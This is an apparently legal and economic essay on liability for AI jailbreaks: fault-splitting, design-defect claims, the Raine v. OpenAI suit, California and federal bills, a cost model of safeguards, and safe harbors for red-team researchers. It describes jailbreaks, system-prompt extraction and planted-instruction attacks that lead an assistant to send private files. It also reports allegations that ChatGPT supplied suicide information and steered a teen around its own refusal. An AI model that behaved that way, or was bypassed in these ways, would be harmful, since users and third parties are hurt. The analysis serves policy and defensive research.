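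Providers build guardrails because they expect people to ask for dangerous things, and some of them to keep trying after a refusal. A company that built a filter against malware requests can hardly claim it did not foresee that people would want malware. If the jailbreak was already well known, that argument is very unlikely to succeed.

The defence is more likely to succeed when the harm is unlike anything the guardrail was meant to prevent. Suppose a user jailbreaks a model to write a love poem that its filter for sexual content should have blocked, then uses the poem to lure someone to a robbery. The weak filter contributed to the crime in a sense, but it was not meant to prevent robbery. A provider might also succeed if an expert used a completely new technique, although a jury could still find that the provider should have expected someone to discover one.

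### Dividing the fault

Most disputes over a jailbreak would probably end with the blame divided. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each responsible person a percentage of the blame. Comparative fault works very differently for an injured user than for an injured stranger.

Suppose a California jury puts 80% of the fault on the user who jailbroke a model and 20% on the provider. The injured person has $100,000 in medical bills, and the jury adds $200,000 for pain and suffering.

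- If the user is the one injured, their award falls by their own 80%. The provider pays 20% of $300,000, which is $60,000.
- If a stranger is injured, they have no fault to subtract. California lets them collect all of their economic losses from any one wrongdoer, but only that wrongdoer's own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The provider could have to pay the full $100,000 plus 20% of $200,000, for a total of $140,000. It could then try to recover some of that from the user, who may have no money.

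Many other states would give the injured user nothing, because they bar plaintiffs who bear more than half of the blame.

Juries can assign a large share of the fault to a criminal and still hold a careless business liable. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's parking lot sued the bar over poor lighting and security. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim.

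A weak guardrail would increase the provider's share of the fault. A well-known jailbreak could increase either side's share, because the provider should have fixed it, but a user who pastes it in has clearly decided to get around a refusal. A hacking conviction might shift more of the fault to the user, since jurors may blame a convicted hacker more than a customer who broke the terms of service. If an injured third party sued, the conviction would probably reduce the damages the provider owes rather than eliminate them.

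### Design defect and safer alternatives

Under strict product liability, an injured person must show that a defective product caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A claim over a chatbot therefore depends partly on whether the chatbot is a product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

Some judges have avoided deciding whether a chatbot is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts that examine particular features and ask whether each one resembles the safety mechanisms and controls that product law already covers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida let design-defect claims proceed while leaving open whether the chatbot was a product. The case settled before the court decided those claims, according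 to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

California courts use two tests for defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second, called the risk-benefit test, the manufacturer has to justify the design once the plaintiff shows that it helped cause the injury. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

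In a jailbreak case, the alternative design might be a filter that a competitor already used, or a fix for a published method. Providers' test results could be strong evidence. Anthropic's 2025 filters stopped most test attacks while refusing few additional ordinary requests, so a rival without such a filter would need a good explanation for not having one.

The plaintiff would still have to show that the lack of a safeguard caused the injury. Someone who had already tried forty versions of a request might have kept trying until one got past a better filter, or switched to another company's model. This possibility weakens suits over determined jailbreakers, but it is less of a problem where a user got through almost by accident.

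In California, misuse is a complete defence to these claims only if the manufacturer proves that it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the injury. Otherwise, misuse affects only how fault is divided.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known case in which a provider has blamed a user for bypassing its safeguards concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. He had talked to ChatGPT for months about his distress. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and offered to help him write a note. Their claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

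The design claim does not depend on a jailbreak. The Raines allege that OpenAI first programmed ChatGPT to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm. They say OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. If they prove this, they can show the jury an unusually good alternative design, because OpenAI had already built and used it.

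In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. To the extent that anything did, it blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by the news site Futurism. It said he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT while underage and by getting around its safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively.

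The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). The complaint's allegations support this reply. It alleges that ChatGPT had itself mentioned an innocent purpose for which it could help with such questions. It also alleges that when ChatGPT later resisted a question and offered crisis resources, Adam gave a purpose of that kind and ChatGPT answered.

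If a jury accepts that account, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that the bypass was unforeseeable. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI's terms of service also weaken that argument, because a provider that forbids users to bypass its safeguards must expect some of them to try.

The terms may do little to increase Adam's share of the fault either. California lets minors cancel most contracts and judges a child's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age. In its answer, OpenAI raises "unauthorized use" as a defence to a claim for compensation, and it does not appear to have accused him of violating the CFAA.

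OpenAI has a stronger argument about causation, which doesn't depend on whether Adam got past a safeguard. Under a California rule from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a careless act generally doesn't count as the legal cause of a suicide unless it produced an uncontrollable impulse. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts also bear on whether he would have died even without ChatGPT.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the case with eleven others against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition. His order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all twelve cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination trial judge was assigned. No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence. The coordinated cases also raise questions about free speech and the reach of Section 230, the federal law that shields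 websites from liability for other people's content, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

### Suits by people who never typed a prompt

Some of the other suits against OpenAI come from people harmed by a user. These suits don't appear to involve a jailbreak, but they test how far a provider can rely on the user's wrongdoing as a defense.

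One killing led both the user's estate and the victim's estate to sue OpenAI. In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued in a California state court, and that suit became one of the twelve coordinated cases. About three weeks later, Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal suit, which is continuing, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both suits claim that ChatGPT fed his delusions. A jury could reduce the award to his estate because of what he did, but it would not have that reason to reduce the award to hers.

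A woman has also sued in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI can make these arguments about foreseeability and duty without claiming that he bypassed any safeguards.

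Jane Doe's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against OpenAI includes a claim for negligent entrustment, which applies when someone gives a dangerous thing to a person they have reason to think will misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. In what appears to be the same case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Negligent entrustment could suit some jailbreak cases well. A provider whose logs record one customer repeatedly trying to get instructions for hurting people knows much more about that customer than about the general public, and it can close the account.

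*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed new complaints against OpenAI in a single week in October. *Raine* still appears to be the only prominent case in which the provider has blamed a user for getting past its safeguards.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, created by AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

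Lawmakers were worried about Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) analysis cites the case but found no example of this defence succeeding anywhere.

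A provider can still argue that a user deliberately jailbroke the model and should bear most of the blame, because the law's final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that an early version would exclude this evidence. The state Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

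A provider cannot argue that the model decided by itself to ignore its training. It might instead argue that the user's clever wording caused the harmful answer. The two defences could be hard to tell apart at trial, because refusal training works only most of the time, and the same model would sometimes have given that answer to a plain question. If the plaintiff's expert shows this by repeating the plain question a few hundred times, the provider's defence begins to look like the forbidden one.

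The section more directly affects a company whose AI agent breaks into someone else's system without being told to, since the company then has no user to blame. It also applies to people who use AI, so a jailbreaker who ran a model's malicious code could not escape liability by saying that the model had chosen the target.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would write some of these rules into federal law. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue AI developers in federal court.

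Under the bill, a developer is strictly liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A common jailbreak would almost certainly count as foreseeable misuse. The injured person would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the danger, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

The bill would also make jailbreakers liable. It defines a "deployer" to include someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, and treats a deployer as a developer if they intentionally misuse the system contrary to its intended use and that misuse is the proximate cause of harm. Both the user and the company could therefore owe damages to a third party. How they would divide those damages is unclear, because the bill makes each of them "jointly and severally liable" for the portion that their own conduct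 caused. Joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the whole amount from either wrongdoer, so a court would have to decide whether each owes only their own portion or can be made to pay the full amount.

A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification" that it had not authorized or reasonably anticipated. This exception might protect a company whose customer retrained a model to remove its refusals. It should not cover an ordinary jailbreak, because a prompt does not modify the model.

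The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so the stranger whose bank account was emptied would have a claim that California negligence law might deny them. It would void terms of service that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, but OpenAI could still cite its terms as evidence of what it considered misuse.

The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* tracker shows no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

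### How the four cases would come out

Most jailbreaks in Case 1 injure nobody, so the provider owes nothing. If the account holder acts on a dangerous answer and gets hurt, they can sue the provider, but their own fault will reduce the award and in many states eliminate it. If they hurt someone else, they are liable. The provider may also owe a share, especially if it had left a well-known jailbreak unfixed and the victim was physically injured.

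Case 2 rarely injures anyone except the operator whose instructions leaked. If that operator built its service on another company's model, the provider's liability to it would depend largely on their contract. An operator that put customers' details or a database password in its system prompt could face claims from those customers. It would struggle to argue that the extraction was unforeseeable, because people have been extracting system prompts for years.

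The person with the stolen key in Case 3 has clearly violated the CFAA, but others may still be liable. If that person uses the model to injure a stranger, the stranger could ask whether the provider ignored obvious signs that the key was stolen, or whether the customer had left it somewhere public. Weak guardrails matter only if better ones would have stopped the harmful answer. The customer's own loss may just be a large bill, and the contract with the provider would normally determine who pays it.

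A provider is most exposed to liability in Case 4, although the attacker looks more like a hacker than the user in Case 1 does. The victim bypassed nothing and has no fault that would reduce the damages. Planted instructions are a familiar attack, so the provider could not easily argue that they were a superseding cause, and § 1714.46 would stop it from blaming the assistant. The victim could propose a simple alternative design, in which the assistant asks for permission before sending private files to anyone new. The provider's best defences would be any limit on liability in its terms and the difficulty of valuing lost privacy.

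## How each liability rule affects the incentive to build strong safeguards

A provider has more reason to spend money preventing injuries if it expects to pay for them than if it expects a court to blame the jailbreaker. Whether the law treats a jailbreak as hacking could therefore affect how well companies guard their models.

Economists have mostly studied this effect in ordinary accidents. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. If a provider can stop a kind of theft with a $1m filter, and the possible victims would have to spend $50m protecting themselves, the provider should pay for the losses from that theft.

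Often more than one party can take precautions against a harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how different liability rules affect each of them in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's approach to AI and warns that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any that faces no liability will tend to spend too little on preventing it.

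Both the provider and the user can prevent harm from a jailbroken model, the provider by building better guardrails and the user by not misusing the answer. A stranger who loses money to the model's malware can do very little about the model. In the textbook case, by contrast, the two parties are the person who causes an accident and the person who suffers it, such as a driver and a pedestrian.

When a court divides damages between a provider and a user who can both pay, making one pay more usually means the other pays less. Criminal punishment can avoid this tradeoff because a judge can send the user to prison while the provider still owes the victim the full amount. The law can therefore give both a strong reason to prevent the harm.

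### A worked example

Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that someone will jailbreak a provider's unprotected model and do $100m of harm to strangers. A moderate safeguard costs $1m a year and reduces the chance to 4%. A strong one costs $3m a year and reduces it to 1%. These numbers are invented to compare the rules.

The total expected cost is the price of the safeguard plus the chance of harm multiplied by $100m. That comes to $10m with no safeguard, $5m with the moderate one and $4m with the strong one, so the strong safeguard is best for everyone taken together.

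The provider will choose the strong safeguard only if it bears enough of the harm. If its share is *s*, its expected cost in millions of dollars is 10*s* with no safeguard, 1 + 4*s* with the moderate one and 3 + *s* with the strong one. To minimize its cost, the provider buys nothing if its share is below one sixth, the moderate safeguard if its share is between one sixth and two thirds, and the strong one if its share is above two thirds. The bar in *Weidenfeller* bore 20% of the fault for the attack in its parking lot, and a provider with that share would buy only the moderate safeguard.

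Suppose that bypassing any guardrail is a crime, even if the guardrail is just a sentence in the system prompt that costs nothing to add and stops nobody. Every chance of harm then falls by the share of misuse that the threat of prosecution prevents, which might be half or only a tenth.

| Safeguard | Total cost with no prosecution | A tenth of misuse deterred | Half of misuse deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
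| None, or a token one | $10m | $9m | $5m |
| Moderate | $5m | $4.6m | $3m |
| Strong | $4m | $3.9m | $3.5m |

If prosecution deters half of misuse, the moderate safeguard becomes the best choice, because the strong one would cost $2m more and prevent only $1.5m more harm. If the law punished users but did not hold the provider liable, the total cost would be $5m, since the provider would stop at a token guardrail. The total would be $4m under full provider liability without prosecution, and $3m under full provider liability with prosecution.

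If prosecuting users deters only a tenth of misuse, relying on it alone costs $9m, more than twice as much as full provider liability alone. At that rate, adding prosecution to provider liability saves just $100,000 a year. Prosecution alone would have to deter more than 60% of misuse to do better than full provider liability alone.

For serious harm, a tenth seems more realistic than a half, since someone planning a $100m theft already risks many years in prison.

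### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that everyone who ought to pay can pay. A typical jailbreaker doesn't have $100m, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make them bear the cost of what they do. A jailbreaker can be sent to prison whatever their wealth, but the police still have to find them, and the four people Microsoft named in the stolen-key case lived in four different countries.

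A provider may also be unable to pay full damages. Suppose a start-up has $15m and causes $100m of harm. It can lose no more than $15m, so it has the same incentive as if it were liable for 15% of the harm, and it buys no safeguards. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance could help, especially if the insurer inspected the safeguards before setting the premium.

Enforcement costs money too. A saving of $100,000 a year might not cover one complicated federal investigation, let alone a trial and a prison sentence. The $1m saving in the example where prosecution deters half of misuse might justify the expense. Lawsuits against providers also cost money, including fees for experts on both sides to argue over how a filter works.

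An offence would also discourage people who look for flaws in order to report them. In the example, this matters a great deal if prosecution deters little misuse. If having fewer testers raised the strong safeguard's failure rate from 1% to 1.2%, and prosecution deterred a tenth of misuse, the total would be $4.08m, slightly worse than with no offence.

The example also counts only the provider's own spending as the cost of a safeguard. It leaves out the burden on users, such as a network administrator whose legitimate question a filter refuses. A provider that owed the full amount for every harmful answer but lost only a little revenue for every mistaken refusal might block far too much.

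### Four rules compared

Lawmakers could make it an offence to bypass any guardrail, or only a strong one. They could also make the provider pay for every harm, or only when it has been careless. The next table shows what each rule would cost in the example. In the table, bypassing any guardrail is also an offence under the last two rules.

| Rule | No misuse deterred | A tenth deterred | Half deterred |
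|---|---|---|---|
| Any guardrail triggers the offence, and the provider owes nothing | $10m | $9m | $5m |
| Only a strong guardrail triggers the offence, and the provider pays unless it has one | $4m | $3.9m | $3.5m |
| The provider always pays | $4m | $3.9m | $3m |
| The provider pays if careless | $4m | $3.9m | $3m |

Making jailbreaking an offence only when the guardrail is strong would do little by itself to encourage providers to build strong guardrails. A provider that owes victims nothing has no reason to spend $3m so that prosecutors can charge its customers. In the table, the provider builds the strong guardrail under this rule only because it would have to pay for the harm if its guardrail were weaker.

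*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes limits on when a developer can argue that a jailbreak broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm. The developer would have to prove who the user was and that the user jailbroke the model, and perhaps also that its own safeguards were adequate. The paper would allow this defence only when the jailbreak was sophisticated, and calls it "unconscionable" to let a developer with weak safeguards use it.

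That is a sensible limit, but a judge would have to decide which jailbreaks are sophisticated, which raises the same measurement problems as any rule about a guardrail's strength. The rule can also lead providers to overspend. If prosecution deters half of misuse, a provider would still buy the strong safeguard to escape liability, even though the moderate one would be cheaper overall.

When the provider always pays, the provider, not a court, decides how good a guardrail should be, and it knows the most about its own system. It also bears the cost of any remaining harm, so it may withdraw a model that isn't worth the risk. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, wants this kind of strict liability for developers of the most powerful systems, but only for catastrophes. Its thresholds include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries and $1bn in property damage. A $100m theft would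 fall well short, so the provider in the example would owe nothing under the proposal.

The institute also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the underlying model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a related limit on liability. In its economic model, a provider sells access to other businesses. Under some conditions, making the provider liable changes neither safety investment nor profits, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. A provider with close competitors might find that harder, but the result is a good reason not to assume that greater liability always leads to better guardrails.

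Making the provider pay only if it was careless gives the same totals as making it always pay, provided that judges get the standard right. American judges often compare what a precaution would cost with the harm it would prevent. With no prosecution, moving from the moderate safeguard to the strong one costs $2m and prevents $3m of harm, so skipping it would be careless. A provider that buys the strong safeguard spends $3m and owes nothing more, while one that buys only the moderate safeguard expects to spend $5m.

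However, judges could easily get the standard wrong. If most of the industry used the moderate safeguard and a court accepted that as good enough, providers would have no reason to go further, and the total would be $5m. Judges would also need some idea of how much prosecution deters misuse, because if it deters half, the strong safeguard is no longer worth its price.

Courts would get better information if providers tested their systems and kept the results. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating a developer as knowing about any risk identified in its AI's logs or its own internal assessments. This rule would stop companies from ignoring bad test results, but it might also encourage them to run fewer tests. A court could prevent that by also treating a failure to test as careless.

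### Whether a cheap guardrail can buy legal protection

Copyright law protected the DVD industry's encryption even though it was weak enough for a teenager to help break it. If hacking law protected every guardrail in the same way, a provider could write a one-sentence restriction in a system prompt and accuse anyone who bypassed it of a crime, without spending anything on a better filter.

If jailbreaking were a crime, a provider probably still couldn't escape all liability by blaming the jailbreaker, since under present tort law a crime that the provider should have foreseen usually doesn't excuse it. But criminalizing jailbreaking could weaken the incentive to build strong safeguards just by reducing the provider's share of the blame.

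Suppose that without the offence, juries would assign 30% of the fault to the provider. The provider buys the moderate safeguard, and the total cost is $5m. Now suppose Congress makes bypassing any guardrail a crime, and juries halve the provider's share to 15% when a hacker has been convicted. If prosecution deters a tenth of misuse, the provider expects to pay $1.35m with a token guardrail and $1.54m with the moderate safeguard. It therefore chooses the token guardrail, and the total cost rises to $9m.

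The provider might cut back on safeguards even if juries kept its share at 30%. With half of misuse deterred, it would expect to pay $1.5m with a token guardrail and $1.6m with the moderate one. The total would stay at $5m, but the expected harm to strangers would rise from $4m to $5m, and taxpayers would pay for the prosecutions that replaced the stronger guardrail.

Defenders of a broad offence can reply that providers have other reasons to build good guardrails, such as protecting their reputation. In the example, a provider that owed no damages would still buy the moderate safeguard if it expected a disaster to cost it more than about $16.7m in lost business, one sixth of the harm. That is a small sum for a large AI company. It would buy the strong safeguard only if it expected to lose more than about $66.7m.

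A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument about products in general in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They thought that customers would often avoid dangerous products even without liability and that regulators already required many safety features, so liability might add little safety for its cost. The argument about customers is weaker for jailbreaks, because the person hurt may never have been a customer and some customers prefer a model that refuses less.

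Government pressure can be much stronger than the threat of liability, as when the Commerce Department's order over Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. The risk of a similar order gives providers a powerful reason to invest in guardrails, regardless of what a jury might decide years later.

Legislatures are adding their own requirements. California already makes large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, that would add annual independent audits for large developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue. The Illinois legislature passed it in May. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that U.S. Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for developers of the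 most advanced models and a power to block unsafe releases. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

These measures address the worry about cheap guardrails best for a few large companies and the worst disasters. They do much less about a smaller company whose chatbot helps someone write phishing emails. The prospect of paying damages may be that company's main legal reason to improve a weak filter.

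### Evidence from other industries

Research on other industries offers some evidence that liability changes what companies spend. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied American manufacturers. They found that higher liability costs were associated with more spending on product research at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. Product research also pays for features unrelated to safety, so the study doesn't show how liability affects safety spending specifically. It is evidence against the claim that any liability must slow innovation.

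Polinsky and Shavell were more doubtful about the benefits. They reviewed studies of several widely sold products and found little sign that liability had made them safer. Regulators already watched those products closely, and buyers could learn about accidents from the news, while AI guardrails have not had close regulatory scrutiny or that kind of news coverage for very long.

Data breaches are a closer comparison, because they also involve a company with weak defences, a deliberate attacker and people who may never find out what happened. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) estimated that state laws requiring companies to tell people when their data has been exposed reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The laws required disclosure rather than compensation, so this estimate doesn't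 directly measure the effect of liability. But disclosure exposes a company to embarrassment and possible lawsuits, and even that combination had only a modest effect.

A victim of a jailbreak has even less chance of learning who was responsible, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it. If victims could trace the harm to the provider only one time in ten, a provider liable for all of the harm would expect to pay for only a tenth of it. That is less than the one sixth needed in the example to make safeguards worth buying, so the provider would buy none. A duty to report serious misuse might therefore do more to encourage safeguards than a stricter liability rule that victims can rarely use.

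### Provider safe harbors

A provider safe harbor shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, and its effect on safety depends mostly on those conditions. In the example, if the safe harbor required only a published report, the provider would publish the report and leave the model unprotected. A safe harbor that required the strong safeguard would be much better, but the provider would seek that protection only if it otherwise expected to bear more than half of the harm. If it expected to bear less, buying the moderate safeguard and risking a lawsuit would be cheaper.

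California considered a broad safe harbor and then dropped it. Under the March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, private organizations approved by the state attorney general would have certified AI models. Certification would have been a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage caused by a certified model, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

In its 2025 analysis of *SB 813*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that developers would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required, and called this a "check-the-box" approach to safety. It also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. Businesses using a certified model would have a reason not to look for dangers, since nobody could then show that they had caused harm intentionally.

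McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page reproduces, became law on 9 September 2026 without this presumption or any other liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that follows the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

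The audits are voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but a state agency has until the start of 2028 to write the rules for approving auditors. A company may pay its own auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, which partly addresses the committee's concern about certifiers competing for clients. A provider can use a good audit to show that it wasn't careless, but an injured person can still argue that the audit missed something.

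The main federal proposal is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability for errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to:

1. publish a "model card" describing the product's training data, tests, limits and safeguards;
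2. publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including its system prompt, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety;
3. give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it can fail.

The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product can fail. It would lose the protection if it missed the deadline and the delay then caused harm. The bill would not protect recklessness or willful misconduct.

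The RISE Act has little to do with most jailbreaks. The user in Case 1 may not be a licensed professional with a client, and malware that does what the user asked for is hard to call an "error". The bill might matter more in Case 2, because a provider that published its system prompt to gain immunity could hardly accuse someone of hacking for reading it. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will expire in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

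An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would offer developers broader protection on easier terms. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that the bill would protect developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill's approach. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Fortune (2026) that this was "a very weak requirement" in exchange for near total protection. He has a point, because a provider could publish an honest report about a careless decision and still qualify.

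*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over what users do with their models. As a weaker alternative, it suggests a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The presumption would preserve more of a developer's incentive to improve its guardrails, because a victim with good evidence of carelessness could still win.

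The White House went further in a framework for Congress on 20 March 2026. It recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this protection to the laws that protect gun manufacturers. Whether it would reward good guardrails depends on the conditions Congress attaches, since unconditional protection would cover even a provider that had built no guardrails.

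Such a shield would also make the definition of hacking much more important to providers. Suppose a customer jailbreaks a model out of curiosity, follows its instructions for a home chemistry experiment, and accidentally injures a neighbour. If jailbreaking is only a breach of contract, the customer's use may not count as unlawful, and the neighbour could still sue the provider. If jailbreaking is a crime, the provider could argue that the prompt alone was unlawful use and that the shield therefore applies.

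## Legal protection for researchers who jailbreak models

People outside the AI companies have found many of the known weaknesses in guardrails. Most of these people are academics or security specialists who jailbreak models already in public use, then report or publish what they learned. If fear of a ban or a lawsuit stops them, criminals may find new flaws first.

### Why outsiders test models and what they risk

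By early 2024, outside testers had published many kinds of jailbreak, and some had used providers' fine-tuning services to remove safeguards in ways the provider could not detect. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) cites these findings as evidence that companies benefit from independent testing. A company's own testers may be too few or too similar to anticipate what people around the world will ask. When a company invites outside testers, it can leave out those most likely to embarrass it.

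In practice, the penalty researchers have faced is account suspension. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most details to protect anonymity. They do describe the case of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. For an academic, a suspension can also stop unrelated projects that depend on the same account.

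A lawsuit is less likely but could do more damage. Jailbreaking usually breaks the provider's terms, and the provider could add claims under the CFAA or Section 1201. Even a weak claim costs a graduate student money to fight. In its 2023 terms, Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". That warning could apply to researchers, because checking whether the generator copies film stills requires getting it to produce some.

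### The 2024 proposal

Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and 22 co-authors asked AI companies in March 2024 to adopt two voluntary safe harbors for research. One would protect testers from lawsuits and the other would protect their accounts.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would bring no Section 1201 claim, treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA, and waive any terms of service that prohibited it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

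A company's statement that research is "authorized" could protect researchers more than its promise not to sue, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorized access against someone who had the owner's written permission. Longpre and colleagues are more cautious and say that a company's safe harbor protects against civil but not criminal liability. A company can't permit people to make images that are illegal to create for any purpose, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide separate protection for testers whose work involves making them.

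Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would review applications for research access promptly and independently, let suspended researchers appeal, and restore any accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests.

Anyone could qualify, with or without a university post, because the protection would depend on what the tester did. Testers would have to stay within the systems the company had opened to research, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or intentionally look at other people's data. If a flaw exposed such data, they would have to stop, report it at once, and delete their copies. These rules would clearly allow a tester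 to coax out the answer in Case 1. To study the attack in Case 4, a tester would have to use two accounts of their own, planting text in one for an assistant in the other to read.

Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company should not have "sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that power at the time. If a company can withdraw its promise whenever it dislikes the findings, the promise does little to reassure researchers whose findings embarrass the company.

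OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the argument to the federal government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research but not research on AI safety.

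### Reporting flaws that several models share

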